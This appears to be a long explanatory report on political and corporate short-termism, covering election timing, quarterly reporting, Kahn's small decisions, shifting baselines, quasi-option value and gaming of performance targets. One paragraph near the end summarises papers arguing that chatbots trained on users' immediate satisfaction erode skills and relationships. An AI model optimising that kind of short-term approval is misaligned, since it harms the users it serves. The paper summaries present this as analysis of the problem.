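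Surveys about later generations also give conflicting results. Ogami reports a British experiment in which most people gave future generations' welfare at least as much weight as their own generation's, and a German one in which most wanted their government to put present needs first. In a cross-national survey, people who expected living standards to keep rising were more willing to make sacrifices for later generations. Under the growth argument for discounting, we would expect the opposite, since richer successors need less help.

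Some of the disagreement may arise because Healy and Malhotra studied votes on what governments had already done, while Jacobs and Matthews asked about a proposal. An American experiment in Ogami's review found that people discount a policy's effects less when they look ahead to them than when they look back on them. A party might therefore win support for promising a flood bank in its manifesto but get little credit for having built it.

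### Does an approaching election change decisions?

If elections cause short-termism, politicians should become less willing to impose early costs as a vote approaches. The evidence in Ogami's review is mixed. In election years, the share of renewable energy grew more slowly in rich countries, and democracies passed fewer climate laws. Ruling parties in 125 countries tended to produce fewer new environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But another study of rich countries found that election years had no effect on carbon dioxide emissions. In the US House of Representatives, members of both parties, including those who had received large donations from oil and gas companies, were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election.

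A fall in climate laws is weak evidence on its own, because parliaments may pass fewer laws of every kind while members are campaigning. The American result also suggests that elections can push politicians towards long-term policies when those policies are popular and an industry lobby opposes them.

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022 and asked them to imagine a badly worn bridge. Plan A was a quick repair that would last ten years. Plan B was a new bridge that would take five years to build, disrupt traffic throughout, and last at least sixty years. Plan A would always finish before the next election, and Plan B after it.

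Most politicians chose the new bridge in all three years. Those with an election coming soon were no less likely to choose it than those whose election was far off, and individual politicians did not become less likely to choose it as their own elections approached.

Politicians' support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points in 2021, when the researchers rewrote the question to stress long detours and angry residents. The drop cannot all be attributed to the extra disruption, because the new wording also shortened the repair from four months to ten weeks.

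Politicians' beliefs about voters mattered more. Nearly half (48%) thought voters focused on the short term, and 35% thought they focused on the long term. The first group was 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge. Politicians may plan for the short term because they expect voters to be impatient, whether or not voters are. But Sheffer and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs, so politicians who dislike long projects may instead be attributing the same dislike to voters.

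The null result on elections also has limits. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so an approaching vote may not worry them. The decision was hypothetical, so no real constituents had to sit in traffic, and voters may be more patient about bridges than about taxes or pensions. The researchers also measured the time until the next election in years, so they could have missed a change in the final weeks. Their findings are evidence against the idea that elections shorten every politician's horizon, but they are less informative about a minister in a close national race.

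### When governments invest anyway

A government with a comfortable lead can lose some votes and still stay in office, so it has less to fear from policies that impose costs now for benefits later. It is also more likely to be in office when the benefits arrive. In case studies of pension reform in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, the political scientist Alan Jacobs found that governments needed this kind of safety to make such policy investments. Petrol taxes in rich democracies also tend to be higher where elections are less competitive.

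Electoral safety matters more for some investments than others. Jacques studied party manifestos in rich countries and found that parties with a better estimated chance of entering government devoted more of their manifestos to technology and infrastructure. Promises on education were most common in the closest races, probably because parents, students and teachers see the benefits fairly soon. Manifestos contain only promises, but spending follows a similar pattern. Ogami reports that when governments reduce their budgets, they cut infrastructure and research more than education and childcare.

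This suggests that, for the regional government, a close election may help the school more than the flood bank. Safe seats also have a drawback, since the security that lets a government survive anger over a new tax also protects it when a roof collapses.

Sharing power can also protect an investment. If parties usually govern in coalitions, or the opposition can block a reversal, today's government can expect to have some say over the project after it loses an election. In Sweden, local politicians who saw little risk that successors would reverse a policy were less likely to think they had to choose between long-term investment and winning votes. Jacques found that electoral competition had no effect on promises of investment in countries with strong checks on the government. The same checks could also help a party stop the flood bank from being built.

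Governments can also pay the people who would lose from a policy. American legislators from districts with many jobs in carbon-intensive industries are less likely to vote for carbon taxes, but generous unemployment benefits make them more willing. Germany brought industry and other interest groups into a commission that agreed to end coal power by 2038, with large payments to the affected regions and companies. Such bargaining is expensive, and it works only for losers who are organised enough to take part, which leaves out people not yet born because no organisation bargains for them.

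Compensation may matter to ordinary voters too. In European surveys covered by Ogami's review, education spending was popular until people learned that pensions or unemployment benefits would have to shrink to pay for it. Voters who reject such a trade may still care about the future but want to protect people who need help now.

### Whether longer terms help

Comparing countries with long and short terms reveals little, because the countries differ in many other ways. Assigning terms by lottery allows a fairer comparison. After Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, members of its lower house drew lots for terms of two or four years, so that half the seats would come up for election every two years. In 2001 senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years.

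The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi used both lotteries in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011). They compared attendance, committee work, speeches and bills, and found that legislators with longer terms generally did more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if politicians worked mainly because they faced an election. Dal Bó and Rossi argue that legislative work is an investment. A complicated bill can take years to pass, and a legislator who may be gone in two years has less reason to start it.

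Rocío Titiunik found something similar in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where state senators draw lots for two-year or four-year terms after redistricting. In *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (2016), she reported that senators with two-year terms abstained from more votes, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent more campaign money. They did not seem more responsive to their constituents. Texas has only 31 state senators and Arkansas 35, so the combined results are more reliable than those for any one state.

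Lotteries assigned the term lengths, so the longer terms probably caused the extra work. That work may not have served the distant future, because a busy legislator can sponsor a bill that defers costs as easily as one that pays for a flood bank. The lotteries also changed only individual legislators' terms, while the governing parties kept the same electoral timetable.

Banning re-election would remove politicians' need to impress voters. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a one-term limit increases long-term investment, but politicians make less effort and voters can no longer keep the able ones. The limit is worthwhile only if the private rewards of office are high and long-term policies matter more than effort and ability.

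Even a much longer electoral term would include only a small share of a long-lasting project's benefits. If a flood bank's benefits have a fifty-year half-life, doubling the term from four years to eight raises the share that arrives within the term from about 5% to about 10%.

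## Quarterly reporting and company investment

Investors judge the managers of listed companies far more often than voters judge a government. In the United States, these companies publish results every quarter, and shareholders can sell within minutes of reading them. Money spent on research or staff training lowers this quarter's profit, while the benefits may take years to appear. Critics of quarterly reporting argue that companies therefore invest too little.

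Many economists have doubted this. A company that gives up good investments is worth less, so investors who understand what it is doing should pay less for its shares. Managers who care about the share price would then have a reason to keep investing.

### Why managers cut investment even when nobody is fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers sacrifice good investments even though investors are fully rational. Bonfiglioli and Gancia's later model of governments that neglect maintenance uses the same logic.

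In Stein's model, a company's yearly earnings depend partly on its lasting strength and partly on luck. Investors cannot separate the two, so they use this year's earnings to help predict later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings at next year's expense, for example by cutting customer service. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year at a high interest rate, and investors cannot see how much managers borrow.

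Suppose a company would earn 100 units a year if its managers did not shift earnings between years. Instead, every year they bring forward 10 units of earnings, which reduces the next year's earnings by 12. Each year the company gains 10 and loses 12 because of the year before, so it reports 98. Investors know this and add 2 back, so they judge the company's strength correctly, but the company still earns 2 units a year less than it could.

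If the managers stopped bringing earnings forward this year, they would still have to absorb last year's cost of 12, and the company would report 88. Investors, assuming that earnings had been brought forward as usual, would add 2 and conclude that underlying earnings had fallen to 90. If they carried a fifth of that drop into their forecasts, they would expect 2 less in each future year. At a discount rate of 10%, the company's market value would fall by 20, even though its managers had made a good decision. Better results next year would come too late for a manager who has to sell shares or fight off a takeover now.

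The model gives the lowest return at which a manager will keep an investment, called the hurdle rate:

1 + hurdle rate = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the return investors require, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that she will sell at this year's price, and α is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the hurdle rate equals r, which is best for the company. If r is 10%, π is 5% and α is 0.2, the hurdle rate is 27%. The manager would then turn down an investment returning 20%, even though she plans to keep 95% of her shares.

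The model applies only to spending that investors cannot easily observe. Investors can see whether a company has built a factory, but money spent on keeping customers loyal looks much like any other running cost. Stein warned that this makes the theory hard to test, because the cuts it predicts may not show up separately in a company's accounts.

### What executives say they would do

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, at 401 companies. Of these executives, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next.

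Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's profits, and newspapers compare the results with them. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reports that almost half of surveyed executives would reject a project worth more than it cost rather than miss the analysts' forecast. A 2004 draft by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal put the share who would avoid a project worth much more than it cost to meet the forecast at 55%.

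The sacrifices may not be large, since the executives said they were willing to give up small or moderate amounts of value. Most thought this was the right choice because a missed target can cause turmoil in the company's share price. Graham and colleagues suggest that investors react so strongly because they believe most companies can find an extra cent or two of earnings per share when they need it, and so suspect that a company that can't may have hidden problems. This closely resembles the trap in Stein's model.

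Only about one in ten of the executives the researchers approached took part, and they may not be typical. Surveys also measure what people believe, which may differ from what they do. Executives had little reason to claim falsely that they would waste shareholders' money, but they may have blamed the stock market for decisions they made for other reasons. The survey is good evidence that managers feel pressure to sacrifice value, but it cannot show how much investment companies lose as a result.

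### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Terry looked for the same behaviour in company accounts. His main data covered about 1,500 American listed companies between 1990 and 2018, which did about half of the country's research and development in 2018. Profits clustered at or just above analysts' forecasts, and surprisingly few companies narrowly missed them.

R&D spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met their forecasts than at companies that just missed. A broader category of spending that includes advertising and administration grew 3.5 points less, while spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Accounting rules can explain the contrast. American companies subtract R&D from profit immediately but spread the cost of a factory over many years, so cutting R&D raises this year's profit more than cutting the same amount from factory spending.

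Growth in the companies' new patents over the next four years was also about 23% lower, so they may have done less research rather than just relabelled the spending. Their managers also had something to gain, because chief executives and finance chiefs earned about 3.6% more when their company just met its forecast, and they were less likely to leave the following year.

Terry does not treat these differences as the effect of meeting a forecast. Companies choose whether to meet it, and a healthy company can more easily withstand a cut in research. The pattern is better understood as a sign that some managers adjust their spending to reach the forecast. It concerns companies very close to the forecast, so it is not enough on its own to estimate how much R&D the whole economy loses.

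### Reporting more often in the United States and Britain

If quarterly reports cause managers to underinvest, companies should invest less when they start reporting more often. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970 (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. It compared the change in investment at companies affected by a new rule with the change at other companies over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

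Companies that had to report more often reduced their yearly capital investment by about 1.5% to 1.9% of their total assets, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia*. Their efficiency and sales growth later declined, CPA Practice Advisor reports, which suggests that they were not just cutting wasteful projects.

Britain required listed companies to publish updates between their half-yearly reports from 2007 to 2014. "Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting" (2017), by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, found no meaningful change in investment when the rule began. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. The companies that stopped did not invest significantly more or less than those that continued, but they did receive less attention from analysts.

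Both findings could be right, because the two countries made different changes. The British rule let companies describe their business in words without giving a profit figure, so they could report without the risk of missing a profit target. Before the changes, British companies already reported twice a year, while some of the American companies reported only once. Investors in 2007 also had many other sources of news about a company, so an extra report probably changed their opinions less than it would have in the 1950s.

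The British study may also have missed a small effect. The rule took effect in the year the global financial crisis began, which makes changes in investment harder to interpret. Few companies stopped reporting quarterly after 2014, and those that did chose to, so they may have been companies whose investors had never focused much on quarterly results.

The American result does not fit Stein's model perfectly. He expected managers to avoid cutting investment in factories and equipment, because investors can see it, but capital investment fell. This may be because the half-yearly reports of the time left out the detailed balance sheet, so investors might not have noticed a postponed factory until the annual report. But postponing a factory adds little to short-term profit, so managers would not have gained much by hiding the delay.

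### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. A company that chose half-yearly reports would replace its three quarterly reports with one mid-year report and keep filing an annual report. It could change its choice each year, and it would still have to disclose certain important events as they happened.

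The public had until 6 July to comment on the SEC's proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) reported in August that the SEC had received more than 5,000 comments. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the proposal for overstating its benefits and understating its harms. The SEC still listed the change as a proposed rule in early December 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expected the SEC to finish some of its major disclosure rules in early 2027.

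In its own analysis, the SEC accepts that less frequent reports could reduce the pressure on managers to focus on the short term, but considers them less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. Executives' pay and companies' own profit forecasts may matter more. Lower compliance costs are a more certain benefit. The SEC estimated that companies could save over $200 million a year, the Los Angeles Times reported.

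Less frequent reports could also harm long-term investment. If shareholders learn about a bad decision three months later, managers have more time to make it worse. Investors who know less about a company may also demand a higher return, which makes it more expensive to raise money for new projects.

Britain's experience after 2014 is probably a better guide to the proposal than the American changes of 1955 and 1970, because British companies were also free to keep reporting every quarter. If American companies respond the same way, most will keep reporting quarterly. The SEC could not estimate how many would switch, and it expects some of those to still publish quarterly earnings voluntarily.

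### The case that stock markets are patient

Even shareholders who plan to sell next month can benefit from a project that will take ten years to pay off. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can make money as soon as the share price rises in response to the investment. The next buyer takes over the claim to the later profits. Frequent trading could still do harm if it moved share prices for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, because the extra risk might raise the cost of capital.

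Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, looked for wider signs of damage in "Stock-Market Short-Termism's Impact" (2018). If the stock market were forcing American companies to neglect the future, their R&D spending should have been falling, but it was rising. Capital spending had been weak, but it was also weak in rich countries whose companies depended less on stock markets. Investors had also made Amazon one of the world's most valuable companies although it had reported little profit for years.

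Critics had accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. In "Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?" (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan argued that if they had been right, decades of poor investment should have reduced profits, but profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies, should also have earned exceptional returns by taking up the long-term projects that listed companies rejected, but Kaplan found little sign that they had.

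In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen made an earlier version of the argument about highly valued young companies. He pointed out that investors paid high prices for start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech, which were investing heavily and losing money. Stein replied that investors can learn little from current earnings about the future of a company whose main product does not exist yet. In his model, α is low for such a company, so its managers gain less by inflating this year's results. A fund manager told him that analysts joked about not worrying about technology start-ups' current earnings until they turned positive.

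Jensen also cited evidence that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment. Stein replied that we should expect this if managers reject too many projects. If a manager only approves projects that she expects to return at least 27%, investors have good reason to raise the share price when she approves one.

Roe and Kaplan make a strong case that short-termism has not crippled American companies, but their evidence does much less to rule out a moderate effect. High profits can come from weak competition as well as good investment, and total R&D can rise while individual companies cut some useful research. Amazon's share price is evidence that investors will wait for profits from some companies, but managers of an established manufacturer may still feel pressure to meet the next forecast.

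### Lasting values that earn no profit

In Terry's model, a policy can be good for shareholders and bad for everyone else. Managers enjoy running large research programmes, partly for prestige, and would spend more on them than the owners want. Boards therefore penalise managers who miss profit targets, which raises the value of the average company by about 1%.

Research also benefits people who do not own the company. Competitors learn from its discoveries, and customers may get a new product for less than it is worth to them. Terry estimates that pressure to meet targets reduces economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and people's welfare by about 1%. At that rate, output would be about 0.25% lower after five years and about 5% lower after a century. An effect of this size would be very hard to detect in the national figures that Roe and Kaplan used.

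The estimates depend on the model, especially on how much society gains from R&D beyond what the company earns. They change little when Terry allows for private companies that face no pressure to meet profit targets. He studied only this pressure, so other causes of corporate short-termism could add to the cost.

Some lasting values never become profits for anyone. If a listed timber company owned an ancient woodland, its share price would reflect the present value of the profits investors expected from the land.

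Patient investors would count timber sales many decades ahead, so they might want the company to look after its young trees. But people walk in the wood for free, and nobody pays the company for having trees that are four hundred years old, so neither adds to the share price, however far ahead investors look. If a plantation of fast-growing conifers would earn more, patient investors could be the first to recommend felling the old trees. Colin Clark's whale owner also had an unlimited planning horizon, and could still profit by driving the whales to extinction.

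The old trees would affect the share price if visitors paid to see them, if a conservation charity offered to buy the land, or if the government fined the company for felling them. Each of these would turn the wood's value into money the company could gain or lose. Allowing the company to report its profits twice a year instead of four times would not do that.

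## How small decisions and short-term measures erode lasting values

Many lasting things disappear without anyone deciding to destroy them. A regional government might approve a car park at the edge of an ancient wood one year, a row of houses the next and a cable trench the year after that. Each approval might be sensible on its own, but together they could destroy a wood that hardly anyone would have voted to lose.

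### The Ithaca railway

The economist Alfred Kahn named this problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, the town in New York State where he taught. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only reliable way to get there in all weather. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), many people went by car, bus or plane when they could, and commuters were dismayed when the railway closed the line in May 1959 because it earned too little.

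The passengers had been choosing one trip at a time, while the railway had to make a single long-term choice about the whole line. On a sunny morning, a passenger compared taking the train that day with driving. Her fare was too small to save the line, so she had no reason to consider its survival. The fare also covered only the ride, although she may have valued knowing that a train would still run in the next snowstorm.

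Suppose 1,000 residents each spend $30 a year on train tickets, and the line costs $40,000 a year to run. It earns $30,000, so it closes. But if each resident would have paid $50 a year to keep the trains available, the line was worth $50,000 to them, and closing it left them worse off.

Kahn proposed a test in which residents would ask themselves how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If they would have pledged more than they had actually spent, he counted the closure as a market failure to the extent of the difference. But the pledges would also have to cover the cost of the service. If residents would have pledged only $35 each, the railway would have been right to close the line, even though they valued it at more than they spent. Real pledges are also hard to collect, because each resident can hold back and hope that the neighbours will pay.

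In this example, even a resident who cared as much about 1980 as about 1959 would have taken the car on a sunny morning, so a lower discount rate would not have saved the trains. She needed a chance to decide about the line as a whole.

### Losses that nobody chose

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the natural world in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Odum pointed out that nobody planned this loss; landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one after another. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time, and together these projects reduced the flow of water into the Everglades and made droughts and fires there worse.

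Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if anyone had asked, but he cited no survey, and some residents may have preferred the houses and harbours. His examples are good evidence that large losses can occur without anyone making a large decision, but weaker evidence that most people would have rejected the result.

Officials who appraise projects one at a time can miss cumulative loss even when every figure is correct. The first housing estate beside a lake may add too little sewage and runoff to matter. The twentieth may add the same amount and cause thick algae, because the lake already holds waste from the other nineteen. An official who assesses only the first estate will rightly find little harm, and one who assesses only the twentieth may conclude that the lake was already in poor condition.

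Short planning cycles contribute to the problem by splitting a long series of choices among several governments. A longer cycle would solve only part of it. Even under a twenty-year plan, the roads department, the housing department and fifty private landowners could each take a piece of the wood without considering the others. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole wood. Odum favoured stronger environmental authorities at higher levels of government, but he warned that they often get stuck in their own procedures and leave the choices to lower levels by default. Politicians find it easier to rule on one piece of land than to agree on a plan for a region. Odum thought research grants and academic posts also rewarded scientists for working on small, short-term problems.

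### Each generation's idea of normal

People may fail to stop a gradual loss because they do not notice how much has gone. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and their smaller size becomes the new normal. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

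Suppose each government in the region serves four years and clears 5% of the wood it inherits. Each could call its record moderate, but after a century, 25 governments would have left about 28% of the original wood (0.95^25).

Photographs from Key West, Florida, document a decline of this kind. Crews there take paying passengers fishing for the day and hang the largest catches on a board at the dock. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 of these fish in pictures from 1956 to 2007, using the height of the board as a scale. Their estimated average weight fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. The early boards held large groupers and sharks nearly two metres long on average, while the 2007 boards held mostly small snappers.

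Part of the change came from conservation rules that banned catches of two large kinds of grouper in the 1990s, but the decline remained clear when McClenachan left out protected species. Passengers were catching smaller kinds of fish, though apart from the sharks, the fish within each group were mostly not shrinking.

Customers paid the same for a trip even though the catch had become much poorer. We would expect this if each new group of passengers took the current fish as normal. But McClenachan measured fish and prices, and did not ask passengers what they thought a big fish was. Some may have known about the decline and been happy to pay for a day at sea.

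In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience saw the state of nature. Of the studies' 77 measures, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of those 64, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or reported a greater decline. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

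The count is less decisive than it looks. Soga and Gaston recorded only the direction of each result, whatever its size or statistical significance, because the studies were too different to combine. They warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference may not have published their results. About 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, so they are weaker evidence about voters or ministers. In many of the studies, researchers also asked people how much the environment had changed. A fisher of 70 has seen more years of decline than one of 25, and would report a bigger change even if the younger one knew the history perfectly.

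Some studies have found little or no effect. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) asked people with different amounts of experience about the numbers of six bird species. Experience made no significant difference to their estimates of current or maximum numbers, or to the targets they would set. The researchers concluded that any effect a larger sample revealed would probably have been too small to matter in practice.

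For *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about medicinal trees and shrubs in two communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a badly degraded forest and the other beside a protected one. The researchers expected a wider gap between young and old near the degraded forest, but views of how the plants had changed were fairly similar across age groups. They also mapped who had taught whom about the plants, and found that the network near the protected forest would probably survive the loss of species better. Two communities are too few to settle whether forest degradation shifts people's baselines, but older people can apparently pass theirs on to younger ones.

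An institution can also adopt a recent baseline when older records still exist. In 2012 Britain's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years to set restoration aims for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the committee thereby ignored two centuries of lost wildlife and did not consider restoring the fish communities. A baseline can shift this way without anyone forgetting the past, because officials choose the start date and recent data are usually easier to obtain and compare.

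### The value of keeping a choice open

A forgotten baseline does less harm if a later government can restore what was lost. Fish may return once people catch fewer of them, but nobody can replace a centuries-old wood within a lifetime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations can be biased towards irreversible steps such as felling an old wood. The bias appears when planners will know more later but calculate now as if they would learn nothing.

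Suppose the regional government plans over two periods, without discounting. Cleared land earns 6 units in each period, so clearing the wood now yields 12, and clearing it at the start of the second period yields 6. A survey during the first period will show whether the wood protects the region's drinking water, and the two results are equally likely. If it does, keeping the wood will be worth 20 units in the second period. If it doesn't, keeping it will be worth nothing.

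| Plan | If the wood proves worth 20 | If it proves worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Commit now to keeping it | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep it, then decide after the survey | 20 | 6 | 13 |

An official who compares only the first two plans will clear the wood, because 12 is more than 10. But the government could instead keep the wood for one period, then clear the land and earn 6 if the survey finds no benefit. This plan averages 13, so it is the best of the three. The 3-unit difference between 13 and 10 is the quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages.

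The result depends on the odds. If p is the chance that the wood is worth 20, keeping it and deciding later yields 20p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 14p. That is more than the 12 from clearing it now when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Committing to keep the wood is better than clearing it only when p is above 60%. Between 43% and 60%, an official who ignores the chance to learn will destroy a wood that the government should have kept for now.

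The information also has to arrive in time. If the survey has only a one-in-two chance of being finished before the second period, waiting is worth 11.5 on average, and clearing is better again. The chance would have to be above two in three for waiting to be better. A government that postpones a decision "until we know more" but doesn't pay for a survey gains very little by waiting.

If people could restore the wood instantly and for free, the government should clear it first. It would earn 6 units in the first period, then restore the wood if the survey favoured it. This plan would average 19 units. In the original example, the government should wait because nobody can undo the clearing.

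Frequent planning is an advantage here. A government that fixed its policy for both periods at the start could expect at most 12, while one that reconsidered after the survey could expect 13. The danger is a short planning window. If the window covers only the first period, clearing earns 6 and keeping the wood earns nothing. A terminal value would correct this if planners set it at 13 for the standing wood and 6 for the cleared land. If they valued the standing wood at 10, they would leave out the value of being able to decide after the survey, and would still clear the wood.

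When decisions are small, a government can overlook the value of keeping its future choices open. A car park that takes 1% of the wood seems to limit those choices only slightly, and a survey would cost more than the lost choices are worth. A hundred such decisions could remove the whole wood, and all of those choices with it, before anyone thought a survey worthwhile.

Quasi-option value can sometimes favour acting now. For the minority language, delay is the irreversible choice, because a later government can close a nursery but cannot bring back the last fluent speakers. Acting is also sometimes the only way to learn. If the region's engineers need to build one stretch of flood bank to find out whether the soil will support the rest, building that stretch now can be worth more than waiting. Waiting can also waste money that people need now, such as when a family stays in damp housing years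 longer than necessary.

### Rewards for what can be measured

A government might understand this and still reward its staff for the wrong things. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that include several tasks in a 1991 paper. If an employer can measure one task well and another badly, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. The employer may then do better with a weak reward or a fixed salary alone.

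The head of the minority-language nursery, for example, might have 10 hours a week to divide between recruiting families and speaking the language with the children. The government can count the children enrolled at the end of the year, but it will not know for 15 or 20 years how many still speak the language. Suppose h hours on either task are worth 10h − h²/2 units to the region, so each extra hour adds a little less than the one before. The head values both tasks as much as the region does, until the government offers her a bonus for each hour's worth of recruiting.

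She moves hours into recruiting until another hour there, including the bonus, is worth as much to her as another hour with the children. Without the bonus, that last hour of recruiting would be worth less to her than an hour of teaching, by the amount of the bonus.

| Bonus per hour of recruiting | Hours recruiting | Hours with the children | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 75 |
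| 4 | 7 | 3 | 45.5 | 71 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each increase in the bonus improves the figures in the annual report but makes the nursery worse. With the largest bonus, the government's nursery is full, but nobody there teaches the language.

The example assumes that the bonus doesn't make the head work longer and that the two tasks compete for her time. If good teaching attracted families by word of mouth, a bonus for enrolment might improve both teaching and enrolment. The fixed salary works only because she cares about her job. A head who worked only for a bonus would teach no more under a fixed salary than under a badly designed reward.

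Holmström and Milgrom's theory applies to any result that arrives after the review date, even if it will be easy to measure later. An auditor who checks the nursery after four years cannot yet count how many of its children will speak the language as adults. A short evaluation period therefore leaves a lasting value unmeasured. The managers Stein describes, who cut customer service to raise this year's earnings, face a similar pressure from investors.

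### Job training in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the American government used short-term measures to reward local centres that trained people on low incomes. A centre could earn extra money if enough of its trainees had jobs and good wages when they left or about three months later. Congress wanted a lasting improvement in trainees' earnings, but rewards based on earnings years later would have come too late to guide the centres.

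The programme also ran a large experiment that randomly assigned applicants to a group that could have the training or one that could not. Researchers could therefore estimate how much difference the training made, which a count of employed trainees cannot show, since some would have found work anyway. Using this evidence, James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith found in "The Performance of Performance Standards" (2002) that the short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the training's long-term effects. A centre could therefore look successful at the review date without having done its trainees much lasting good.

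Centres also changed their behaviour to suit the measure. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke reported in 2004 that centres timed their records of trainees leaving so that outcomes would be counted when they looked best, and that this gaming made the training less effective. The choice of applicants seems to have mattered less. Heckman and colleagues found only a small gain or loss in efficiency, if any, from accepting mainly those who were easiest to place, which critics had expected centres to do.

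Heckman and colleagues showed that the rewarded measure was a poor guide to lasting benefit, but not that centres would have done better without it. Courty and Marschke's finding comes closer to showing harm. But targets do not always divert effort. The English health service put hospitals under heavy pressure to shorten waiting times, while Scotland's did not. Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two and reported in 2010 that waits fell in England without apparent damage to less closely watched care. They looked at patients' health at discharge, so the researchers could have missed harm that took years to appear.

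Two papers apply the same reasoning to AI. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers train chatbots largely on users' immediate satisfaction, which leaves out slower effects such as lost skills and weaker friendships. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms which replace junior staff with AI see savings quickly but lose the apprenticeships that produce their future experts. Neither paper presents new data. Denton and colleagues review existing research, including a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. Rohde calls the paper a conceptual synthesis and relies partly on studies of older coding tools. The argument about apprenticeships would be weaker if AI systems could also do the checking that experts do now.

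Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work, with one person doing the measurable tasks for a strong reward and another doing the rest on a fixed salary. The regional government could pay a recruiter for each family that enrols and let the nursery head spend all her time with the children. The head's work would still be hard to judge, but no bonus would distract her from it.

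## Impact statements, indexes and long-range reports

Many proposals for protecting the future work by supplying missing information. Research offices study long-term trends, impact statements forecast the effects of a particular law, and accounts and indexes track whether lasting things are improving or declining.

Information most directly addresses neglect caused by a lack of knowledge. When the cause is weak motivation or institutional pressure, a report helps only if it makes neglect embarrassing or damaging for those responsible.

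### Research bodies inside government

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, oversaw the office. John and MacAskill report that it produced 750 studies, on subjects from health to space technology. In a 1990 study for the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful.

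Staff can find a report useful without anyone changing a decision because of it. John and MacAskill also cite an estimate that OTA's studies of synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped save about $60 billion. The government had planned to subsidise plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. Oil prices fell sharply in the same years, which weakened the case for the plants regardless of OTA's studies, so the studies probably don't deserve credit for the whole sum. The government also saved the money by dropping a long-term investment, so better information about the future can be a reason to spend less on it.

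Congress could ignore OTA's reports without giving a reason. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking to cut Congress's own budget, stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. John and MacAskill think its closure probably made Congress worse at thinking about future problems, though they don't compare decisions before and after. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

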